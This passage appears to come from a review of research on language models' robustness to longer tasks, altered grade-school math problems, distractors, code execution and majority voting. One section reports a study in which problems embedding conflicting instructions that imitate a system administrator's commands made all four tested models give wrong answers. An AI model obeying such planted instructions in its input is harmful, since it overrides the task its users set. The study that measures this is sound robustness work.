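With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every 288-move puzzle but no 255-move puzzle, so the number of moves cannot explain the failures. At the hardest moves, the model usually wrote one checker too many in a long run of the same colour, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share. The hard moves also differed between models, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. Predicting ahead helped because GPT-5.2 often got a hard move right when it came in the middle of a sequence that had started correctly. But for o4-mini with 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD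 used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with about 460,000 for one call per move.

Copying errors should matter less if the model can hand the bookkeeping to a program. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6. Their task hides a rule made of many small logical terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must find the next term. To find it, the model first has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

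| Known terms | Opus 4.8 | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 with code | Sol 5.6 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Four of the six failures in the last cell were server errors. The known terms in the prompt were always correct, so the models were not building on their own earlier mistakes. But each answer involves a long computation. With 127 known terms, it takes roughly 2,000 small checks, because about half the terms matter in each of the 32 rows.

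Koplow and colleagues also let two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, solve one problem by writing and running a program. They then turned off code execution and gave the models the next problem, leaving the working program in the prompt. Both models scored below 1%, about what guessing would give, and three chances to revise did not help. The models could not carry out a correct procedure at that length, even one they had written themselves.

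Even with tools, models do worse on longer projects. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on one task at 13 steps was about a fifth of its short-task level. The score fell least when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 32 of 77 long tasks, and many of the models tested made good progress on tasks they did not finish. These long tasks differ from short ones in more than their number of steps, so the scores do not isolate the effect of length as the puzzles do.

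*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated scientific investigations. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short ones but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a scripted solver solved 13. In a further set with 12 to 20 stages, the model failed 32 times. In 29 of those failures it had left space unused in the notebook provided for its results, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context.

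## Altered grade-school math problems

Researchers can also test models by changing the names, numbers or surrounding facts in short word problems. Most of these experiments start from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school problems from 2021, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes a few steps of basic arithmetic. Because GSM8K is so popular, many models have probably seen its test problems in training, and a high score may partly reflect memorization.

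### One problem in four versions

| Version | Problem | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mia buys 5 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 4 pencils away. How many are left? | 26 | Solving the problem, or remembering it |
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 9 pencils away. How many are left? | 47 | Applying the same solution to values the model has not memorized |
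| Irrelevant sentence | Mia buys 5 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 4 pencils away. Her brother owns 12 pens. How many pencils are left? | 26 | Telling which facts matter |
| Extra step | Mia buys 5 boxes of 6 pencils, gives 4 pencils away and sells half of the rest. How many are left? | 13 | Carrying a solution further |

The extra step makes the problem harder for anyone because it adds another chance to make a mistake. New names don't make it harder, but new numbers do if they have more digits. The sentence about pens requires no extra calculation, but the solver has to decide to ignore it. Psychologists have found that irrelevant information lowers the accuracy of some children and adults too.

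### Irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a dataset called GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K training problems. They chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and 60 of the 100 need only two steps. Just before the question, they inserted one sentence from a template with three settings:

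- the topic is close to the problem's (a bus ride in a problem about fairground rides) or remote from it (someone's shoe size);
- the person is connected to a character in the problem, such as a neighbour, or is a stranger;
- the number is within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or it is not.

They checked by hand that no inserted sentence changed the answer. The full set has 58,052 problems, and they tested on a random sample of 4,000. The table gives accuracy in percent for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, with one demonstration in every prompt except the last.

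| Prompting method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | With an instruction to ignore such facts | With an irrelevant fact in the demonstration | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| Python program, run by an interpreter | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstration | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | | |

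In one problem, the task is to calculate what Maria spends on soap in a year if a bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model's solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months. With chain of thought, the model never used the 10 but still answered $96 instead of $48.

The way Shi and colleagues selected the original problems probably inflates these gaps. The same chain-of-thought prompt scored only 60.3% on a broader set of GSM8K problems. Some of the 100 originals may have passed the selection by luck, in which case even a harmless change would lower accuracy on them. But selection can't explain why some added sentences lowered accuracy more than others. With chain of thought, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Sentences about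 a relative or neighbour of a character also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers, while the size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved every altered version of a problem for only 6% of the 100 originals with chain of thought and 18% with least-to-most. These low percentages exaggerate how often the model fails, because the sample contains about 40 versions of each original. A model that solved each version with probability 95%, independently, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

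The instruction told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions". The altered demonstration mentioned that a girl called Liz has four peaches, which its solution ignored. With chain-of-thought prompting, the instruction and the demonstration had almost the same effect. Since the instruction contains no worked example, the model evidently could already ignore a fact but needed a cue to do so, which fits task recognition better than task learning. Neither change noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary problems, but even together they recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that chain-of-thought prompting lost on the altered problems. Voting over 20 sampled chains of thought recovered more.

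A prompt with four demonstrations raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but slightly lowered it on problems with distractors and more than two steps, from 70.8% to 69.4%. When the prompt also included the instruction, the four demonstrations lowered accuracy on those longer problems from 76.0% to 70.6%.

### New numbers and extra clauses in GSM-Symbolic

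In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and added conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answers sensible. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models using chain-of-thought prompts with eight GSM8K demonstrations.

Further versions of the problems add clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause that takes 25% off any bill over $10 changes it to $18.

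A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
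|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The widely repeated "drops of up to 65%" are in percentage points. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0% on problems with an added irrelevant clause, a drop of 65.7 points, or 78% in relative terms. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, both versions have the same published accuracy, to the decimal, on problems with new names and numbers. The two versions of Llama 3 8B match despite scoring 61% and 74% on the original problems, so some figures may have been copied from one row to the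 other.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that these models don't reason logically but imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They gave four reasons. Accuracy varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. It was usually lower than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names. It fell at an increasing rate as clauses were added. Irrelevant clauses lowered it for every model.

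Errors accumulate even when a model's method is right, as the last section discussed, and this could explain why accuracy falls as clauses are added. If each clause had the same chance of causing an error, each should cut accuracy by the same proportion. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern well, keeping 88% of its accuracy after the first added clause and 89% of the remainder after the second. Phi-3-mini fits it poorly, keeping 79% and then 59%. But some clauses are harder than others, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, and a discount that applies only above a certain total may be harder than another price band. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did not decline.

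Demonstrations did little to help models handle irrelevant clauses. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B barely changed when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. It also barely changed with eight demonstrations from other GSM-NoOp problems, which made Phi-3 slightly less accurate. Some weaker models did much better with solved versions of the same problem, perhaps because they copied the solution more closely.

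### Chance variation and larger numbers

Desi Ivanova and two co-authors replied to the first two arguments in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. Even if a model's ability stays the same, its score on 100 problems varies by chance. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% across the altered sets. If its answers were independent and every problem were equally hard, chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and 50 such scores would typically span about 18 points. The actual standard deviation was smaller, at 3.0 points.

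Mirzadeh and colleagues reject this standard. They argue that a solver that understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, and one that doesn't should fail them all, so there should be almost no spread. They have a point about names, since renaming a character doesn't change the arithmetic. But their standard requires a solver that understands a problem never to make a careless mistake. A model that uses the right method but makes such a mistake on one problem in five would show the same spread, so the spread alone can't distinguish careless reasoning from pattern matching.

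Mirzadeh and colleagues found the fall in average accuracy statistically significant for most models, but their test treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. A score of 88% on those problems has a standard error of 3.2 points. They accept that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a test that keeps the link between each original and its 50 versions:

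logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ · altered + uₜ.

"Altered" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uₜ lets each template t have its own difficulty. The effect of alteration, β₁, was significant for 8 of the 20 models before correcting for running 20 tests. If alteration had no effect on any model, about one result would be significant by chance. This is evidence that accuracy drops in some models. The results for the rest are inconclusive, because 100 originals are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

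The altered problems also contain larger numbers. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as their illustration, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original problem has 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get this template's three sums right with the new ranges and with ranges closer to the original. For Phi-3.5-mini the figures were 82.1% and 86.6%, a difference nearly as large as the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B the difference was only 0.8 points. This is an estimate from a single template, but Długosz and colleagues confirmed the shift across the dataset. They measured the size of a problem's numbers as

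γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

summed over the whole numbers written as digits in its text. Mia's problem has γ = 2.1 and Omar's has 2.7. Adding γ to the test made the effect of alteration non-significant in four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% of its equations correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9. So larger numbers explain part of the drop, and how much depends on the model. They don't explain the results on the versions with two added clauses, where 97.1% of equations were correct but accuracy was only 41.8%.

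Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the solutions in the demonstrations in four ways, two in plain language and two as Python code. For five of the eight models, altering the problems no longer had a significant effect with any of the four rewrites. For two of these five models, Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, number size didn't seem to matter much either, so Długosz and colleagues attribute the original drop to patterns learned in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed the same explanation for language models in general. In Phi-2, the drop remained with reworded text but disappeared with code, which suggests that trouble with arithmetic caused it. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

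### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 63%, a drop that neither chance nor large numbers in the problems can explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that using the clause was often reasonable. Because the original GSM-NoOp problems were never released, the experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distracting clauses for GSM-Symbolic problems, which produced 945 usable questions. Models' accuracy fell on these questions by about as much as it had in 2024.

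GPT-5.5 then rejected every clause that it judged a reasonable solver might take into account, which left only 117 of the 945. In one rejected clause, an item was on sale for €12 last month. In another, three of a player's baskets were later changed from three points to two. On the 117 that passed, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by between 0 and 2 points.

This is good evidence that ambiguity inflates the accuracy drop in such tests, but not that it explains the whole drop. The filtering model may also classify clauses that easily mislead models as ambiguous, so the filter could have removed the hardest fair questions along with the unfair ones. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12% when used as the filter, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. With 117 questions, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 2 points, so a small real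 effect could go unnoticed.

The published examples from the original set vary in clarity. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the donated items don't count. The kiwi problem is clearer, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect whether it should be counted. Giving the original questions to people would show how many are fair.

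### Distraction in controlled tests

A computer can also generate problems in which the added information is irrelevant by construction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, represent each problem as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities determine which others. The program marks the path that leads to the answer, adds 1 to 15 quantities that are not on that path, and turns the graph into sentences about shops on a campus. All arithmetic is modulo 5 (only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts), which rules out large numbers as a cause of errors.

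In five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered the share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. A single wrong equation makes a whole solution count as wrong, so the low starting levels are weak evidence of how the models do on ordinary problems. Final-answer accuracy was higher and fell less. Distractors did more harm in longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and δ rises from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five for Grok. But the exponent of 0.49 doesn't fit the figures above, because it would multiply Grok's 57% error rate by 3.8, and the actual rate rose to 81%.

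They also further trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 such problems. After training on problems without distractors, it solved 36% of problems of familiar length that had distractors. After training on problems with many distractors, it solved 78%, and it did no worse on problems without them. Much of this weakness therefore seems to come from training on problems where every fact is needed, as in most of GSM8K.

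In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at up to five levels of intensity. Automatic checks, some done by language models, kept 4,473 of the altered problems. The prompts had no demonstrations. In the middle rows of the table, problems are weighted by how much of their text changed. The last row gives the average credit for recognizing that a question rests on an impossible premise.

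| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Spelling errors and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
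| Impossible premise | 7–8 | 7–8 | 7–8 | 47 |

Golsefid defines a model's collapse as the first level at which its accuracy is below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when irrelevant sentences were added, and it did so at the mildest level. Phi-4-mini was the weakest model on the originals, but it lost no accuracy from irrelevant sentences and a lot from spelling errors. Resistance to distraction evidently doesn't depend only on general ability, and a single robustness score would hide this.

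The accuracy of all four models collapsed when problems contained conflicting instructions, some of which imitate commands from a system administrator. A model that obeys one gives the wrong number because it followed the wrong instructions, not because it failed at the mathematics. The problems with impossible premises are more informative. Three of the models nearly always calculated an answer to these instead of objecting, though GPT-4o-mini graded the responses and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones. Ishraq and colleagues found similar behavior on olympiad problems with contradictory premises.

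### Running code instead of reasoning in text

If part of the drop comes from arithmetic, the drop should shrink when the model writes a program and an interpreter does the calculating. Both kinds of code prompt removed the effect of larger numbers in the tests by Długosz and colleagues. But the interpreter doesn't check whether the program uses the right facts. In GSM-IC, an irrelevant sentence lowered the score for programs by 28.6 points, more than for any other method. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) cites a similar pattern in GSM-Plus, an earlier set of altered GSM8K problems. With changed numbers, accuracy dropped by 11.8% for programs and 14.0% for reasoning in text. With irrelevant information, it dropped by 41% to 44% for programs and 32% to 39% for text.

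Kutakh compared three methods with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. "Broke" is the number of problems the model solved only in the original version, and "fixed" is the number it solved only in the altered version.

| Method | Originals | Altered | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought in text | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
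| Program written and run step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Text did slightly better on every measure, but the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.096) and may depend on very few templates. In one problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannoli he bought or all those now in the house. Both code methods failed 9 of its 11 altered versions, while text failed 2. Without this template, most of the difference in broken problems would disappear. The comparison covers only changes to names and numbers, where a model this accurate at arithmetic without an interpreter has little to gain from one.

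All three methods also failed every version of a problem about filling a flower bed 111 feet long with flowers one foot wide, 1.5 feet apart. Kutakh takes this as a sign of pattern recognition, but the answer key seems to be wrong. Exactly 45 flowers fit. In the problem, Pat already has 17, so the other 28 cost $168 at $6 each. The model's answer was about $162, while the key gives $342, which comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 and ignoring the width of the flowers. One template supplies about 1% of the test items, so this key alone could account for nearly a third of the errors that remained with text reasoning.

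## Majority voting over sampled chains of reasoning

On the word problems with irrelevant sentences, self-consistency recovered more of the lost accuracy than any change to the prompt. Whether it does so elsewhere depends on how a model's sampled answers are distributed on each problem, because voting succeeds only when the correct answer is the most frequent one.

### How a vote changes accuracy

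Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and each sampled chain is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five chains is right if at least three of them are:

P(vote correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This gives 68% for p = 0.6 and 32% for p = 0.4. If p is 0.6 for every ordinary item and 0.4 for every shifted one, the accuracy gap between them is 20 points with a single chain, about 37 with the vote, and about 80 with a vote over 41 chains.

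With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes. In this table, ties are broken at random.

| Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities of the wrong answers | One chain | Vote over 5 | Vote over 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 40% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 40% | 39% | 25% |

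The last three rows have the same single-chain accuracy, so single-chain accuracy alone can't predict how accurate a vote will be. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give a more extreme case. Eight of 20 stored responses to a question are correct, and the vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. In practice, answers also often win without an outright majority. Such wins added a median of 5.8 points to voting accuracy across 104 combinations of recent reasoning models and tasks.

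*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof of how quickly a vote settles. Let γ be the difference in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up, and let A be the number of possible answers. A vote over K independent samples returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2).

Halving the margin γ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. The guarantee holds whether or not the model's most likely answer is correct, so when that answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to return it.

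Real test sets mix problems with different values of p. An average accuracy of 40% could mean that the model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case voting changes nothing. Voting can also help at first and then hurt. Suppose that p is 0.9 on half of a set of two-answer problems and 0.45 on the other half. A single chain scores 67.5%, a vote over five chains scores 70%, and a vote over 41 scores only 63%. Accuracy on the easy problems is nearly perfect after a few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling as more are added. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in real models and gave the same explanation.

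### Four letters after two-letter demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on the letter and coin tasks. The demonstrations had two letters or two flips, and the test items had four. They compared one greedily decoded chain with a vote over 40 samples. The last column shows results on GSM8K, whose problems were not chosen to differ from the demonstrations in this way.

| Model | Four letters | Four flips | GSM8K |
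|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 65.8 → 70.8 | 88.2 → 91.2 | 56.5 → 74.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | 70.4 → 73.4 | 99.0 → 99.5 | 60.1 → 78.0 |
| code-davinci-001 | 7.8 → 10.0 | 71.4 → 75.9 | 14.6 → 23.4 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 8.2 → 8.2 | 72.4 → 73.5 | 17.1 → 27.7 |
| UL2, 20 billion | 0.0 → 0.0 | 50.4 → 50.5 | 4.1 → 7.3 |

Wang and colleagues call the gains under this shift "quite significant" for large enough models. They also report that PaLM and GPT-3 can already score perfectly on two letters or flips, so voting narrowed PaLM's accuracy gap on letters from about 34 points to 29. But it removed only 15% of PaLM's errors on four letters, compared with 41% on GSM8K. On the 29% of four-letter items that PaLM still got wrong, the correct string was not the most frequent answer among the 40 samples. Errors that varied from sample to sample would mostly have been outvoted, so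 the model probably repeated many of these errors across samples.

Results on adversarial inference questions were mixed. With voting, PaLM's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 88.4% on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. On the first round of ANLI it rose from 68.8% to 78.5%, which narrowed the gap with e-SNLI from 12.2 to 9.9 points. On the third round it rose only from 60.6% to 63.4%, less than one would have expected from the e-SNLI gain, and the gap widened from 20.4 to 25.0 points.

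Wang and colleagues also tested flawed demonstrations. They replaced the numbers in the written reasoning with random ones but kept the final answers, so a solution might state that 7 + 6 = 5. With a single chain, this lowered LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 14.9%. With voting, the flawed prompt scored 23.4%, higher than the correct prompt with a single chain, and they conclude that self-consistency makes models more robust to imperfect prompts. But voting did not make the model less sensitive to the flaw. The correct prompt scored 27.7% with voting, so the flaw lowered accuracy by 4.3 points with voting and 2.2 without.

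When the demonstrations contained only equations, voting raised LaMDA's accuracy from 5.0% to just 6.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that short equations leave less room for the chains to differ.

### Voting on problems with irrelevant sentences

Shi and colleagues combined self-consistency with each of their prompting methods on GSM-IC, using 20 samples per problem from code-davinci-002. The last column shows the percentage of original problems for which the model solved every altered version.

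| Prompting method | Originals | Irrelevant sentence added | Gap in points | Every version solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95 → 96 | 72.4 → 88.1 | 22.6 → 7.9 | 6 → 30 |
| Least-to-most | 94 → 99 | 77.5 → 93.4 | 16.5 → 5.6 | 18 → 45 |
| Python program | 83 → 91 | 54.4 → 74.6 | 28.6 → 16.4 | 5 → 13 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstration | 44 → 76 | 29.0 → 64.3 | 15.0 → 11.7 | 1 → 1 |

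Voting narrowed the gap for all four methods. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since a model that solves 95 of 100 original problems has little room to improve on them. But with chain of thought, voting removed 57% of the errors on the altered problems and 20% of those on the originals. The 20% figure rests on a single problem, so the comparison is rough. The distracting sentences seem to have caused mostly errors that the model made in some chains and avoided in others.

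The bottom row shows that voting can help even when most chains are wrong. If the sampled chains were about as accurate as the single greedy one, roughly 29% of them were correct, yet the vote was right on 64% of the problems. For the correct answer to win more than half of the votes on that many problems, at least 32% of the chains would have to be correct. So on some problems the correct answer must have won with fewer than half of the votes, because the wrong votes were split among different numbers.

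With both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 sampled chains reached the correct answer on 99.7% of the altered problems. Majority voting was correct on only 88.1% with chain of thought and 93.4% with least-to-most. On most of the problems that voting still got wrong, the correct answer was among the samples but another answer appeared more often.

### When 64 samples do worse than one

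*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tests majority voting on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

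These figures are compatible because the backfire rate counts small and large losses equally. If 30% of the samples are correct and most of the others agree on one wrong option, voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 30% to about zero. If only 2% are correct, voting lowers the chance by at most two points, but the question counts the same. The largest loss for Qwen was 47 points and the largest gain was 66. The backfire rate is also closely tied to the vote's accuracy. Qwen's most frequent answer was wrong on 125 questions, and voting backfired on 112 of them. On nearly all of the other 13, the model never or almost never gave the right answer, so voting could hardly lower its accuracy.

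Bahuguna then looked for a signal that could show when to vote. The first candidate was agreement, the share of samples that give the winning answer.

| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: winning answer correct | Llama: questions | Llama: winning answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

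High agreement among samples was somewhat informative for Qwen but useless for Llama, whose single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One rule accepted the answer when at least 75% of eight samples agreed and otherwise took a 64-sample vote. It scored within 0.2 points of always taking the 64-sample vote and used about a third fewer samples.

The second candidate was entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low average entropy weakly predicted where voting would reduce accuracy, but a rule based on it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with always voting. One reason is that the average covered the whole chain of about 602 tokens, only one of which is the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

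Bahuguna later measured confidence at the answer token, but only for Qwen. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds of the chosen option over the next best were typically at least 780 million to one. The chain of reasoning had apparently already determined the answer by that point. Confidence slightly distinguished correct from incorrect samples across the whole benchmark, but not among samples for the same question, which are the ones compared in a vote.

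This experiment has no easier counterpart to GPQA, so the results show what happens on hard questions but don't measure the accuracy gap between easier and harder ones. They are relevant to distribution shift because a shift that makes problems harder can increase the number of problems on which the model's most likely answer is wrong.

### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes more often

Bahuguna could not run the test on reasoning models within budget. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times in each mode.

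With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. It rose for both models on all five benchmarks. This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

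On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, both for reasoning models and for models without reasoning. The raw gain was 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for models without reasoning, which started with about three times as many errors.

Giving more weight to confident samples did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. In 2022, Wang and colleagues got 74.1% on GSM8K when they weighted PaLM's chains by their probability and 74.4% with a plain vote.

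### Checking someone else's algebra

Majority voting can also be used when models grade solutions. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave models worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models had to judge whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and identify the first invalid step, if any. Ordinary solutions followed the usual route, while perturbed ones included valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides first. In both sets, two-thirds of the solutions contained an error. The table compares one deterministic answer with a vote over seven samples.

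| Model and judgement | Ordinary solutions | Perturbed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, final answer | 97.69 → 85.83 | 76.30 → 32.04 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, validity of all steps | 98.24 → 99.35 | 54.06 → 31.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, first invalid step | 98.06 → 80.09 | 24.07 → 35.07 |
| Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning, first invalid step | 77.87 → 93.61 | 44.91 → 81.67 |

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting helps when a model's errors are random but reinforces those errors when they are systematic. GPT-OSS rejected 76% of the valid perturbed solutions even without voting, apparently because it mistook unfamiliar steps for wrong ones, and voting cannot remove this kind of error.

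However, voting alone cannot explain the fall from 76.30% to 32.04%. A yes-or-no vote over seven samples is wrong only if at most three are right. Since the vote was wrong on 68% of the items, at most 0.32 + 0.68 × 3/7 = 61% of all the samples can have been right. At least 15 of the 44 points lost must have another cause, such as the switch from deterministic to random sampling. The votes are also inconsistent with each other. On valid perturbed solutions, GPT-OSS's majority answers were that no step was invalid in 95.8% of cases but that all steps were valid in only 18.6%, though the two questions are equivalent.

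Qwen's improvement came after fine-tuning on 27,000 solutions, two-thirds of them perturbed with the same kinds of steps as the test items, so the perturbed test set was no longer out-of-distribution. The result fits the arithmetic of majority voting, since training can make the correct judgement the most frequent one and voting can then remove the remaining noise. It doesn't show that voting would help with a kind of step missing from the fine-tuning data.

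### What agreement reveals about an unfamiliar problem

Wang and colleagues found that agreement among samples correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Agreement can be measured without an answer key, but its relationship to accuracy can change under distribution shift. Suppose a misconception makes a model give the same wrong answer in every sample on 5% of familiar problems and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and the model is unanimous and right on all the others. A unanimous answer is then 95% reliable on familiar problems but only 60% reliable on unfamiliar ones, even though the samples agree completely in both cases.

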